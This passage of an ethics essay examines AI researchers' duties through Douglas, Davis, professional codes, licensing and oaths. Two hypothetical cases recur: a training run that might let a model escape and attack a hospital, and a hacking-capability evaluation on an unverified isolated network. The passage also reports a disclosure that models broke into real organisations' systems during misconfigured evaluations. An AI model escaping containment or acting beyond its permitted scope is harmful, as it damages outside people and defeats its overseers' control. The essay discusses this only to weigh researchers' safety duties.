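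The letter also reveals a gap in his argument. In 1947 he was writing about what other people do with a discovery, but the danger at Bikini lay in the test itself. Similarly, in Ines's case, if the model breaks out during training, the research will have damaged the hospital directly, with no politician or criminal to blame. Bridgman's belief that people have a right to be left alone then counts against the researcher, since the hospital's patients have that right too.

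### Leaving the decision to others

Bridgman's remark about politicians suggests that researchers should find out what is possible and leave governments and firms to decide what to do about it. This division of labour has advantages. Voters can remove a minister but not a physicist, and a scientist who withholds a result because she fears its political effects makes a decision that nobody chose her to make. Oppenheimer (1948), in *Physics in the Contemporary World*, complained that some scientists used talk of responsibility to justify meddling in matters they knew nothing about.

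In the same lecture, Oppenheimer gave the classic statement of another argument, that scientists can't foresee the uses of their work. He said that no scientist can hope to judge what his research will eventually produce for other people, except that sound research will produce knowledge. He did not reject responsibility for results, but he thought that accepting it had achieved very little and never would achieve much. Only minutes after telling his audience that the physicists had "known sin," he said that a scientist's true responsibility was to the integrity and vigour of his science.

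The argument from ignorance is strongest for basic research, years before anyone has an application in mind. The physicists who discovered nuclear chain reactions could hardly have planned for every reactor and bomb that followed. The argument weakens as the harm becomes more specific. Ines can't predict everything that people will do with the finished model, but she has described one way it could do damage next week. The division of labour also works only if the people who decide know what the researchers know. Compton apparently never saw the calculations on whether the atmosphere would burn, so his case counts against relying on it.

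### Douglas's reply

Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, accepts part of the minimal view. She thinks everyone has a duty to consider consequences, and that a scientist's duty to do so doesn't arise from the special power of science. But she denies that being a scientist can excuse anyone from that duty, and names Bridgman as someone who thought it could.

She begins with two ways people can be at fault for harm they didn't intend, using definitions from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A person is reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one without realising it when they should have. For example, a man who burns the brush off a dry field without thinking about where the fire might spread is negligent. If he thinks about it and lights the match anyway, he is reckless. Some risks are reasonable, such as the risk an ambulance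 driver takes by running a red light.

Ines and her manager could be at fault in different ways for starting the same run. If Ines believes that one chance in a thousand is too high for what the run would achieve, and starts it anyway, she is reckless. If her manager got his lower figure by glancing at the plan, he is negligent on Feinberg's account, which counts hasty scrutiny as a kind of negligence. If he studied the plan carefully and his figure is reasonable, he may not be at fault, even if the hospital's systems go down.

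We usually judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have foreseen in the same position. Douglas expects this standard to be easier to apply to scientists than to most people, because scientists constantly discuss the risks and implications of their work with one another. This partly answers Oppenheimer, since a researcher can't call a danger unforeseeable if her field has been arguing about it for years. We still can't blame her for a result that none of her colleagues could have predicted.

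Some roles cancel ordinary duties. Defence lawyers, for example, may keep quiet about a client's past crimes. The legal system can allow this because it gives other people the job of uncovering crimes. Scientists could claim a similar exemption from these duties only if someone else took over the job of weighing the consequences of their work. Douglas rejects the alternative argument that knowledge is so valuable that scientists need no such substitute. If knowledge outranked everything else, she says, we would happily hand over our children for experiments with chemicals, since controlled tests on people may be the only way to understand fully what the chemicals do.

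Anyone who weighed the consequences of research on scientists' behalf would have a very hard job. Scientists make many choices during their work that affect others, such as how to adjust a method or classify an unclear result, and the published report may not mention them. Someone outside the Manhattan Project could hardly have thought to check whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Approving a plan at the start would not be enough, because research rarely goes exactly to plan. An overseer would have to follow the research at every stage and have the power to change the scientists' decisions, which would leave the scientists almost no freedom. Douglas concludes that scientists must either weigh the consequences themselves or lose the autonomy that Bridgman wanted to protect.

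Her conclusion is moderate in practice. She expects most research to continue, perhaps more slowly, and treats Asilomar as an example of scientists doing their duty. But her final step has less force against an employee than against a professor. Ines's company already tells her what to work on, and she might gladly give up a little more freedom if someone else would worry about the harm. A manager can take over her decisions without doing so, however, and losing her autonomy relieves her of the duty only if whoever gains the power uses it to consider the people the run could hurt.

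### Whether a safety team could take over the duty

Suppose Ines's company has a safety team, and her manager tells her that the risk is the team's responsibility. On Douglas's account, this would be true only if the team knew about every choice that matters and could change it. An ethics board that meets four times a year to read summaries clearly doesn't meet that standard. A team that tests finished models before release would act too late to address Ines's worry, which is about what happens during training. Even a team that approved every training plan in advance would miss some important choices. If the model did something strange overnight during training, for example, the engineer on duty would have to decide whether to continue the run.

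The team also needs power. If executives can overrule it, then it only gives advice, and the executives would have to weigh the danger to the hospital. If the company instead let the team stop any run and put one of its members on every shift, Ines would hand over much of her burden. She would also lose some freedom, as Douglas predicts, because someone could halt her work at any moment. The duty would still remain, because the members of the safety team are researchers too, and they can't all claim that considering the consequences is somebody else's job.

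The comparison with lawyers suggests that independence is a further condition. A defence lawyer can keep her client's secrets partly because the police don't work for her client. A safety team inside an AI company works for the business that wants the run to begin, so it may give more weight to delaying the company than to harming strangers. Outside inspectors with the same access and powers would be a more convincing substitute.

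Ines could also share the duty with the safety team instead of handing it all over or keeping it all. Douglas allows for this, and points out that scientists already share the burden with review boards when they experiment on people. If the safety team has studied escapes from test environments for years and Ines has not, she can reasonably give its judgment more weight than her own. She still has to tell the team what she knows, including her estimate of one in a thousand. If the team considers her evidence and clears the run for reasons she can follow, starting it no longer looks reckless. But the team's approval should not change her mind if it never read her memo.

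### Moral scepticism and the ethics of responsibility

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whom Ehni presents as a moral sceptic about science, doubted that any institution could decide what scientists should leave alone. Luhmann described science as a self-organising system that sorts claims into true and false, and thought that moral judgments had no influence on the sorting. He argued that science will sooner or later produce whatever truths there are, however unwelcome, because researchers can break a ban or get round it by working in another country. He also thought that a committee could not settle the matter for everyone, because no institution within society can represent the whole of it.

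The philosopher Hans Jonas shared much of this pessimism, and thought that bans on research and attempts to keep results secret would seldom hold. But he drew the opposite conclusion about responsibility, that scientists must answer for what they do. He argued that they could claim complete freedom only as long as they did no more than contemplate the world. Except in mathematics and cosmology, he thought, scientists now also act on it, because modern science depends on technology for its instruments and technological needs shape what it studies. He asked people to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life."

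Jonas's argument is stronger. Luhmann may be right that bans don't work, but people who ignore a ban can still be at fault, just as we blame burglars even though laws don't stop burglary. Jonas's description also fits a training run well, since the people who start one are making something as well as studying it. His rule is less useful for everyday decisions. It plainly forbids a reckless gamble with the survival of humanity, but it doesn't settle whether Ines may risk an attack on one hospital, because such an attack would not threaten the permanence of human life.

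Ehni's four duties are closer to what she needs, since they include stopping some research and warning the authorities. He derives them partly from the general duty to prevent harm and partly from scientists' competence, because nobody can predict or regulate these dangers without scientists' help. This is compatible with the minimal view if their competence, like the bystander's position beside the drowning child, only explains why a general duty happens to fall on a particular person.

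Ehni also explains why the duties are hard to apply. He uses Immanuel Kant's test of whether a rational person could want everyone to follow a given rule. Everyone could follow the rule "never stop research" without contradiction, but no rational person would want them to, because the research might harm her. So scientists have a duty to stop dangerous research, but it is what Kant called an imperfect duty, like the duty to help people in need. It binds everyone but leaves open when each person must act and how much they must do. The duties can also conflict, since a biologist who stops working on a dangerous microbe can't keep studying it to find a defence. Such difficulties are part of his case for joint bodies.

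The philosopher David Koepsell argued for restraint in *On Genies and Bottles* (2010), starting from the principle in medical ethics that researchers must protect the people they experiment on. He proposed that scientists whose work could lead to catastrophe extend this concern to humanity as a whole, and weigh the possible harm before they pursue or publish that work. This would mean treating the public somewhat like experimental subjects, which is a fair comparison for people who live near a risky experiment and never agreed to it.

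### Whom experts hold responsible for AI risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with the dangers of AI. They used the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds in which people see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may then revise their own. The rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The survey covered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Experts assessed only the risks they knew about, and rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

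Companies that develop general-purpose AI received a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored equally high for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI usually received a 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One participant argued that they lack the power to reduce the risks, so holding them responsible would misplace the blame.

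The experts were not a random sample. About four in five came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Even a better sample would measure only what experts think. Saeri and colleagues point out that the experts disagree about responsibility largely over values, such as how much blame someone deserves for contributing to a harm from a distance, and more data would not resolve those disagreements.

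Even if the experts are right about developers, Ines can't infer her own duty from the company's score. None of the seven categories is specifically for a company's employees, and an employee doesn't take on all of an organisation's duties. A hospital must keep its wards clean, for example, but its radiologists don't have to mop the floors. The rating also combined three things: how far an actor ought to take the lead, how able it is to act, and how much it contributes to the harm. An employee may rank high on one and low on another. Ines would contribute a great deal by starting the run, but she has little power over the company's security budget. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask about the three separately.

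A defender of the minimal view might welcome these results, because the experts placed responsibility on firms and governments, where the division of labour would put it. But the experts also doubted how well firms and governments would cope. They estimated that, if present practices continued, competition between developers and failures of governance each had roughly a one in six or seven chance of leading to catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. Saeri and colleagues add that a developer that slows down for safety loses ground to its rivals, which gives it a reason to lobby for weaker rules. Developers and governments could therefore fail at the same time.

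They also warn of an "accountability sink", in which many people share a responsibility and nobody acts on it. The same thing can happen inside one company. Ines could point to the safety team, the safety team to the executives, and the executives to a regulator who doesn't know about Monday's run. On Douglas's reasoning, Ines may leave the weighing to someone else only if that person is actually doing it, and she would have to check before starting the run.

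## Duties from the professional role and its codes

On the minimal view, an engineer who sees a danger in her work owes strangers no more than a cleaner who noticed the same thing. Professional societies in engineering and computing think she owes more. They publish codes of ethics, and the best-known engineering codes require engineers to put public safety ahead of their employers' wishes. But committees wrote these codes, many engineers have never read one, and some may not belong to any society, so anyone who claims that a code gives these engineers a duty has to explain how.

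### How a role can create a duty

Some role obligations come from a promise. A lifeguard who signs a contract to watch a pool takes on a duty to the owner that other swimmers don't have, and the owner can release her from it by sending her home. Ines's contract likewise gives her duties to her company that the company can waive. The contract therefore gives her no reason to refuse when the company itself asks for something dangerous.

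Other role obligations come from reliance. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) discusses fiduciaries, such as trustees, who use their own judgment over matters central to someone else's welfare. They acquire special duties when they openly or implicitly undertake to act in that person's interest and the person reasonably relies on it. Lange argues that AI developers owe such duties to people who use an AI assistant for months, because the company designs the assistant to seem to be acting for them. This may well be right about users, but the hospital that worries Ines isn't one, and its staff have never relied on anything her company undertook. Lange points out that power over someone's interests isn't enough on its own to create these duties.

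The philosopher Michael Davis has a third explanation, based on fairness between engineers, and it does reach strangers.

### Davis's argument from fairness

In *Do the Professional Ethics of Chemists and Engineers Differ?*, Davis (2002) defines a profession as people in one occupation who have "voluntarily organized to earn a living by openly serving a moral ideal". They must serve it in a morally permissible way and hold themselves to more than law, the market and ordinary morality require. The ideal is, roughly, health for doctors and safe and useful things for engineers. A code of ethics records how the members have agreed to pursue their ideal.

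Each member of a profession gains when the others follow its code. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, imagine engineering without a paramountcy clause, the rule that puts the safety, health and welfare of the public first. Employers would sometimes ask an engineer for something profitable that endangered other people. She could object only as a private person, and the employer could replace her with someone who had no objection. The employer might also treat her scruples as a defect, like a tendency to make errors. If engineers generally put safety first, she can object as an engineer, and her replacement would probably object too.

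Suppose an employer needs one signature on an unsafe design and can ask five engineers in turn, each of whom decides independently. All five will refuse about 59 per cent of the time if each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, but only about 3 per cent of the time if each has a 50 per cent chance. The protection each engineer gets from the code depends heavily on how many of the others follow it.

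The duty comes from taking this benefit. Someone who says she is an engineer gets work partly because employers expect her to do what engineers do. If she ignores the rules whenever they are inconvenient, she gains from other engineers' restraint without showing any herself. Davis calls this cheating, and it is wrong for the same reason as cheating in any other voluntary and decent practice. The wrong is done partly to other engineers, but the rule she breaks protects the public.

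Luegenbiehl and Davis test the argument on the Thiokol executive who approved the Challenger launch after his boss told him to think like a manager. He could cite the risk to his job and the company's future, but he could not accept that excuse from engineers in general. Nearly everyone under pressure to approve something unsafe could offer it, and the code would then protect nobody.

According to Davis, in *Ethics and engineering*, the profession holds that people commit themselves to its code by claiming to be engineers, even if they never promised to follow it. Robert Nozick raised a well-known objection to arguments of this kind. He imagines that your neighbours set up a loudspeaker system, take turns broadcasting music and stories, and one day tell you that it is your turn. You have enjoyed listening, but most people doubt that you must give up a day for a scheme you never joined. Davis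 has a reasonable reply, because people choose to call themselves engineers, whereas nobody can avoid hearing a loudspeaker. The reply is weaker for somebody who came to AI from physics and has never claimed to be an engineer.

His argument also depends on engineers generally acting as the code requires. Luegenbiehl and Davis concede that if they didn't, the code would give nobody a professional reason to obey it. They think the Thiokol engineers' recommendation against launching is evidence that engineers did generally follow the code. This is harder to check for AI engineers, because no single code covers them and outsiders rarely learn how often one of them refuses to do something for the sake of public safety.

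### Engineers and scientists

Luegenbiehl and Davis quote the 1912 code of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, which made protecting the client's or employer's interest an engineer's first professional obligation. According to Davis, the first major American code with a paramountcy clause, which puts the public first, appeared only in 1974, and such clauses then spread quickly. As of 2002, he knew of no purely scientific society that had adopted one.

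Davis illustrates the difference between chemists' and engineers' codes with octanitrocubane, an extremely powerful explosive that the chemist Phil Eaton made with US military funding. Eaton's code as a chemist required him to serve the public interest, so he could treat the risk that terrorists would one day use the compound as one consideration among several, including the advance of chemistry. Engineers doing the same work would have had to put public safety first and build it into what they made. Davis doesn't think chemists should necessarily change their code, because people who gave safety that much attention might be less adventurous chemists.

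On this view, if Ines is a research scientist and the person at the next desk is a research engineer, the same training run could break the rules of his profession but not hers. Ordinary morality still forbids both of them from being reckless, so their duties would differ only where it allows some safety to be traded for something else. Some AI companies call nearly everyone a "member of technical staff", a title that doesn't place them in either profession. It would be strange if a company could reduce its employees' duties by changing their titles. Davis would probably look at how the work is done and what employers expect of their staff, but in AI both are a mix of science and engineering.

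### What three codes require

The three codes most likely to apply to AI work are those of the NSPE, the IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The IEEE is the society that backed the BART engineers in court. The ACM, a society for computing researchers and practitioners, last revised its code in 2018.

| | NSPE | IEEE | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Paramount | Paramount | The public good is the central concern; avoid harm |
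| When the employer overrules you | If life or property is in danger, notify the employer and any other appropriate authority | No specific instruction | If leaders don't reduce the risk, whistleblowing may be necessary |
| Reporting danger | Covered by the clause on being overruled; also report violations of the code | Disclose dangers to the public or the environment promptly | Report signs of risk, after assessing the situation carefully |
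| Whom it addresses | Engineers, with members expected to live up to it | Members | All computing professionals |
| Main sanctions | State boards can discipline licensed engineers under their own rules | Censure, suspension or expulsion | Discipline of members, up to expulsion |

The NSPE code, last revised in July 2019, is the most specific about conflict with an employer. It is also the strictest about secrecy, since it forbids engineers to reveal an employer's information without consent unless the law or the code itself authorises it. An engineer who reports a danger must therefore show that the reporting clause covers what she reveals. The code requires engineers to withdraw from a project and notify the authorities when an employer insists on plans that don't meet applicable engineering standards.

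The IEEE code asks members to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment", but doesn't specify to whom. Its third article asks them not to retaliate against someone who reports a violation, which matters because a manager may also be a member. The ACM code addresses AI work most directly, calling for extraordinary care in identifying and reducing the risks of machine-learning systems. It allows computing professionals to use other people's systems only with authorisation or when the public good compels it. It also warns that careless or mistaken reports of danger can do harm.

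All three have weak sanctions for most AI engineers. The IEEE bylaws (2022) allow expulsion, suspension and censure, but losing membership wouldn't stop anyone from working at an AI company. Luegenbiehl and Davis thought it unlikely that a society would expel or even formally censure an engineer for breaking its code. They noted that states could take away a licence, but that most engineers didn't have one. For most engineers, then, the main penalty is the poor opinion of colleagues who know what they did.

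### An evaluation that nobody has checked

Karim works on the evaluation team at Ines's company. His manager asks him to run a dangerous-capability evaluation tonight, a test of whether a new model can do something harmful. This one tests whether the model can break into computer networks. The model is supposed to attack only practice machines in a closed network. Karim asks who confirmed that the network is closed and learns that nobody has.

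This kind of failure has already happened at Anthropic, which disclosed at the end of July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A month later the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. After these disclosures, an evaluator who skips the check can't claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

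Under all three codes, Karim should first tell his manager that the isolation is untested, and either get it tested or ask someone who can. The NSPE code allows engineers to take on only work for which they are qualified, so if he knows a lot about models but little about network security, he shouldn't certify the network himself. The people at risk are clearly members of the public. In a 1991 essay, Davis proposed that "the public" means those whose lack of information, training or time to think leaves them exposed to what engineers do for their employers. The staff of a clinic whose server the model might attack fit this definition because they don't know that the test is taking place.

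Karim's manager might reply that engineers don't have to make anything perfectly safe. Davis agrees, but holds that an engineer must make a safety improvement that takes no extra resources, and must weigh one that does against the public's other interests. If the check takes two hours, Karim's decision is easy. If it takes three weeks, the manager has a better argument, because the evaluation also protects the public by revealing what the model can do before the company releases it. But the manager can appeal only to the harm that delay would do to the public, not to the company's wish to launch before a competitor.

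Suppose Karim's manager overrules him even though a two-hour check would have settled the question. If Karim judges that life or property is in danger, the NSPE code requires him to notify his employer "and such other authority as may be appropriate". Inside the company, that authority could be the head of security or the safety team. Outside the company, the appropriate authority is unclear, because there is no equivalent of the building inspector a structural engineer can turn to. Under the ACM code, he would make sure he has understood the set-up and then consider whether going outside the company is necessary. The IEEE code's wording covers disclosure to outsiders but doesn't clearly require it. None of these clauses guarantees him legal protection.

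None of the codes explicitly requires him to refuse to start the test. The NSPE's rule about withdrawing applies to work that breaks accepted engineering standards, and he might not find an accepted standard for isolating an AI agent. Luegenbiehl and Davis noticed the same gap in the Challenger case, where the O-ring design was so new that engineers had no manual defining what was safe. His duty to refuse has to come from the paramountcy clause. If he believes the test endangers outsiders but runs it because his manager is impatient, he has put something else ahead of their safety.

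The codes thus give Karim reasonably clear guidance for tonight. They help Ines less, because even if her company has tested its isolation properly, she may still face a small chance of disaster that no quick check could remove. Under the codes, she should raise the concern and put safety first, but they don't set a level of risk above which a run is unsafe.

### Ladd's objection

The philosopher John Ladd rejected the idea of a code of professional ethics in a 1980 essay, calling it an "intellectual and moral confusion". He argued that ethics consists of reflection and argument, and that nobody can settle an ethical question by vote or decree. If a professional society writes rules and attaches penalties, it has made something like a law. The rules may be useful, but calling them ethics doesn't give them moral force. He also thought codes could do harm by making professionals complacent,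 since someone who has broken no rule may stop asking whether she has done wrong.

Davis can accept that a committee has no moral authority of its own. A parliament can't make careless driving right by voting for it, but it can decide which side of the road people drive on. Once drivers rely on that decision, someone who ignores it does wrong. Engineers could likewise have settled on another way to protect the public, and before the 1970s they largely had. But when most of them follow the present rule and rely on one another to do so, fairness, which is part of ordinary morality, gives each a reason to comply.

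Davis himself limits this reply by requiring that a professional standard be morally permissible, just as a promise to do something wicked doesn't bind anyone. If AI companies agreed on a code that forbade engineers to mention a danger to anyone outside their company, engineers would have no duty to stay silent when lives were at stake, even if everyone else complied. Engineers therefore have to judge their code by standards from outside it, which is much of what Ladd wanted.

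His worry about complacency also still applies. In *The Scientist's Code of Ethics*, which *Physics Today* reprinted from its archives, Leys (2004) holds that the harder choices arise when people can't follow their code strictly or don't know how it applies. Leys imagines a mechanic who finds sawn-off shotguns in a car he is repairing. If the mechanic calls the police, Leys thinks, he is acting as a citizen rather than as a mechanic, and he shouldn't expect the gangsters to pay for the repair. Leys sees a scientist who refuses to serve a bad cause as being in the same position. Davis disagrees, at least about engineers, because their codes make protecting the public part of the job. On Davis's view, Karim's objection is good engineering, and his manager has a professional reason to listen to it.

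### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, made a more practical objection in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). By then companies, governments and others had published at least 84 sets of principles or similar statements on AI ethics, and many of them resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks:

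- Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, while AI developers mostly serve companies whose interests may conflict with those of the people affected.
- Medicine has a long history in which doctors worked out what good conduct means in particular situations.
- Doctors have tested methods for turning principles into practice, such as procedures for obtaining a patient's consent.
- Courts, licensing boards and professional bodies can hold a doctor to account.

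The first difference is real, but it doesn't distinguish AI from engineering. Like AI researchers, most engineers work for companies and never meet the people who use what they design. The paramountcy clause exists because the employer's aim and the public's safety can conflict. Davis's theory requires engineers to share an ideal of service, which is a weaker condition than having a patient.

Professional codes can take a long time to develop. American engineers took about sixty years to move from a code that put employers first to one that put the public first. *Software Engineering Code of Ethics* (Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson) describes how the IEEE Computer Society and the ACM set up a joint committee by January 1994 to establish standards for software engineering as a profession. The two societies later adopted a joint code. AI engineers could use much of that work, but software engineers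 in the 1990s did not have to decide how to contain a program that might escape its test environment.

The lack of tested methods matters more for some principles than for others. "Be fair" gives a programmer little practical guidance. "Put public safety first" was a fairly definite instruction for Karim, because people already know how to test whether a network is closed. Nobody has a comparably reliable way to show that a much more capable model will behave as intended, so the paramountcy clause offers little practical help there.

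Mittelstadt's strongest point is about accountability. If engineers can break a code without penalty, each has less reason to expect others to keep it, and on Davis's own account an engineer's duty to follow the code depends on that expectation. Enforcement isn't strictly necessary, since Luegenbiehl and Davis thought American engineers followed their codes even though professional societies rarely punished anyone. But AI engineers work under strong commercial pressure and have had much less time to build the habit. Mittelstadt recommended licensing developers of high-risk AI, among other measures, and did not conclude that codes are useless.

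### Whether reading a code changes decisions

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether seeing the ACM code changes people's decisions. They presented 11 short stories that each end in a decision to 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers. The stories covered matters such as collecting users' data, being honest with a customer and reporting a problem. Only some participants saw the code first. Their decisions did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, from those of the other participants on any story, among either students or professionals.

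This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that an employer can improve conduct by sending everyone a link to a code, but weaker evidence that codes have no effect at all. The experiment divided 105 professionals between two conditions, so it could have missed a modest effect. Participants also responded to hypothetical scenarios, with no manager waiting for their decision and no risk to their jobs. Many may already have been familiar with the principles in the code.

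The result also doesn't bear directly on Davis's argument. He expects a code to help because an engineer who objects can count on colleagues to back her and on a replacement to object too. Reading a document alone before answering a questionnaire creates none of that support. A better test would compare how often engineers report or refuse something dangerous in workplaces where they know their colleagues follow a code and in similar workplaces where they don't. This would be difficult, since firms that take codes seriously probably differ in many other ways.

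### Licensing AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposes requiring a licence to build commercial AI products, to supply the accountability that Mittelstadt found missing. To get a licence, an engineer would complete standard training and demonstrate competence. She would then have to follow mandatory technical and ethical guidelines, which the profession would largely write and enforce, and could lose her livelihood if her work fell below a minimum standard.

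Sharma blames harmful AI on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. Her opening example is the rush to build medical AI during the Covid pandemic. One review she cites examined 62 models for diagnosing Covid or predicting its course from chest scans, and found none fit for clinical use. Their builders had made basic errors with data and testing, and some hospitals used such tools anyway. A licensing exam could plausibly prevent such mistakes. It would help less with Ines's problem, because no examiner knows how an unprecedented model will behave.

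A licence might help more with pressure from employers. If Karim could lose his right to work by running an unchecked evaluation, he could tell his manager so, and the manager couldn't easily get another licensed engineer to run it instead. This is Davis's mechanism with a penalty added. It would work only if the law covered internal tests as well as finished products, since Karim's evaluation happens before the company sells anything.

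The other half of the proposal is malpractice liability, which lets an injured person sue a professional for substandard work. Courts usually judge a doctor by what competent doctors customarily do. Sharma expects a similar rule to protect careful AI engineers, who could show that they followed accepted practice even though something went wrong. She adds that professional status would introduce a duty to third parties, including people harmed by a system they never used.

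The law professor Bryan Choi, who has considered malpractice liability for software engineers, doubts that it suits AI because the field is young and its practitioners don't agree on standards. Sharma replies that this disagreement is the reason to create a profession, since licensing would force practitioners to agree. Until they do, though, malpractice law's deference to custom could make AI less safe. In an ordinary negligence case, a court may find that a whole trade has been careless. In 1932, for example, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most tugs carried none. If AI engineers had the protection that doctors enjoy, and most of them skipped isolation checks, an engineer could defend herself by showing that skipping them was customary.

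Software engineers have shown little interest in becoming licensed. Texas began to license them in 1998, but the ACM opposed licensing as premature and soon withdrew from its joint effort with the IEEE Computer Society. The council that writes American engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013, but decided to drop it after five sittings with a total of 81 candidates. Few employers asked for the licence and most work didn't legally require it, so this is evidence about voluntary licensing. Sharma's licensing scheme would be compulsory, so there is good reason to expect more candidates and more opposition.

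Compulsory licensing also gives people who already have licences an interest in keeping others out. They can require long training or an expensive exam, which reduces competition and raises their own pay. Leys noted that other groups had seen the medical code as a mere restraint of trade. A professional society can sincerely hold public safety paramount and still use it to defend its members' fees. The NSPE code, for example, used to forbid engineers to bid against one another on price, and the society defended the ban in court by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, and the current NSPE code includes a notice that the ban has been removed.

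The risk of protectionism could be greater in AI, where a few frontier developers employ many of the people best qualified to write the standards. They might write rules that their own companies meet easily but that a university laboratory or small firm can't afford to meet. Sharma acknowledges this risk and discusses how to counter it. Two obvious precautions would be to give people outside the industry seats on the licensing board and to require a licence only for work on systems that could do serious harm. Most programmers would then not need a licence, but somebody would still have to decide which systems are that dangerous.

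### Oaths

An oath requires much less of governments and companies than a licence does. The surgeon Suskind (2025) drafts one, named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*. Engineers' promises would include asking before deployment who benefits and who bears the risks, and not creating tools that people can't oversee, control or reverse. The last promise might rule out frontier AI altogether if taken literally, because nobody can guarantee such control over future models, but a loose reading would permit nearly anything that a company called controllable.

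Specialists disagree about the value of an oath for AI researchers. D'Agostino (2022), in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, quotes Valerie Pasquarella, a researcher who welcomes oaths because AI practitioners need no licence and may never meet the people their work affects most. The computer scientist Daniel Roy thinks the analogy with medicine is too weak to guide anyone. D'Agostino also points out that most medical schools no longer require graduates to recite the Hippocratic oath, and that doctors committed abuses in Nazi Germany and in the Tuskegee syphilis study despite their profession's long tradition of oaths.

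An oath has one advantage over Davis's argument. It is a promise, so it binds the engineer who takes it even if nobody else in her field keeps to it. But a promise binds only those who make it, and the engineers who choose to take an oath are probably the ones who least need reminding. If one engineer has sworn not to run an unchecked test, her employer can ask another who hasn't.

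## Duties from the virtues of a good researcher

A code or an oath can tell Karim to put the public first, but he still has to notice the danger, care about it and stand up to his manager. Some philosophers therefore begin with the kind of person a profession needs and work out that person's duties from there. Their approach, virtue ethics, goes back to Aristotle. It derives a professional duty in three steps:

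1. Name the good that the profession serves.
2. Ask which traits of character its members need in order to serve it.
3. Ask what someone with those traits would do in the situation.

Airline pilots, for example, serve people who want to arrive safely. To do that, they need traits such as honesty about their own condition. So a pilot who has slept only two hours tells the airline that she can't fly, even if no regulation mentions her exact case.

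### Practices and professional roles

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave an influential modern account of the first two steps. He called an activity a practice if people carry it on together, have standards of excellence for it, and gain things from it that they can't get in any other way, which he called its internal goods. Farming, chess and physics are practices, but planting turnips isn't. He imagined giving a child sweets to play chess, and more for winning. As long as the child wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. Once he enjoys finding a clever attack, he would lose that enjoyment by cheating. The sweets are an external good, like money or fame, because he could get them elsewhere.

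MacIntyre argued that every practice needs honesty, justice and courage. Physicists can't build on results their colleagues made up, and standards of excellence mean little if referees favour their friends. Courage matters because people who care about a cause will sometimes risk harm to themselves for it, and we may doubt that someone really cares if they would never do so. MacIntyre also distinguished practices from the institutions that house them, such as laboratories and hospitals. Institutions have to pursue money and status, and he thought this would corrupt the practice unless the people in it had these virtues. An AI company is a clear example, since it employs people to find out how a model behaves and also needs to sell the model.

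But people can pursue internal goods and still do harm. In 1954 Oppenheimer told the board reviewing his security clearance that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. Designing a bomb can offer the satisfaction of solving a hard problem, and a team of bomb designers needs honesty and courage too.

*A virtue ethics approach to professional roles* (Oakley and Cocking, 2001) therefore adds that a good profession must be committed to a key human good, one that plays a crucial part in a flourishing life, and that a role within the profession must contribute to that good. Medicine qualifies because it serves health. An anaesthetist who helped a prison carry out executions would use much the same skills as one in an operating theatre, but his role would not contribute to health.

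Good professionals don't think about their profession's aim all the time. *A practical philosophy for doctors?* (Bloch, 2003) describes Oakley and Cocking's view that such professionals are guided by a "regulative ideal", a standard of excellence they have absorbed so thoroughly that they can adjust their motives and conduct to fit it. A surgeon may think only about her stitches while she operates. But if she caught herself recommending an operation because she enjoyed performing it, she would stop recommending it.

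### Physicians and AIDS

In 1987 AIDS was nearly always fatal, and some doctors were very reluctant to treat people who had it. Later studies estimated a health worker's chance of infection from an accidental needle stick at about three in a thousand. Zuger and Miles (1987), in *Physicians, AIDS, and Occupational Risk*, looked at how doctors had responded to earlier plagues and found no consistent tradition to appeal to. Many had stayed with their patients at considerable personal risk, but many had fled, including Galen in ancient Rome and Thomas Sydenham in seventeenth-century London.

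Zuger and Miles then considered whether patients' rights could explain why a doctor must take the risk. They thought a right to health care was mainly a claim against society. It doesn't oblige any particular doctor to treat anyone, because a city could satisfy it by, for example, paying a willing doctor across town. Contract doesn't explain the duty either, because the rules against negligence and abandoning a patient apply only after a doctor has taken the patient on. A doctor who turned away every new patient with HIV would break none of them.

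Instead, they proposed basing the duty on the view that medicine is a "moral enterprise". Treating infected people meets their needs and society's, and affirms what medicine is for, so it is virtuous. This argument follows the three steps: medicine serves the health of the sick, serving it takes compassion and some courage, and a compassionate and courageous doctor would treat the patient. Others have based the duty on consent, training, oaths or a bargain with society, but Malm, May and colleagues (2008), in *Ethics, Pandemics, and the Duty to Treat*, judge all of these insufficient for a pandemic.

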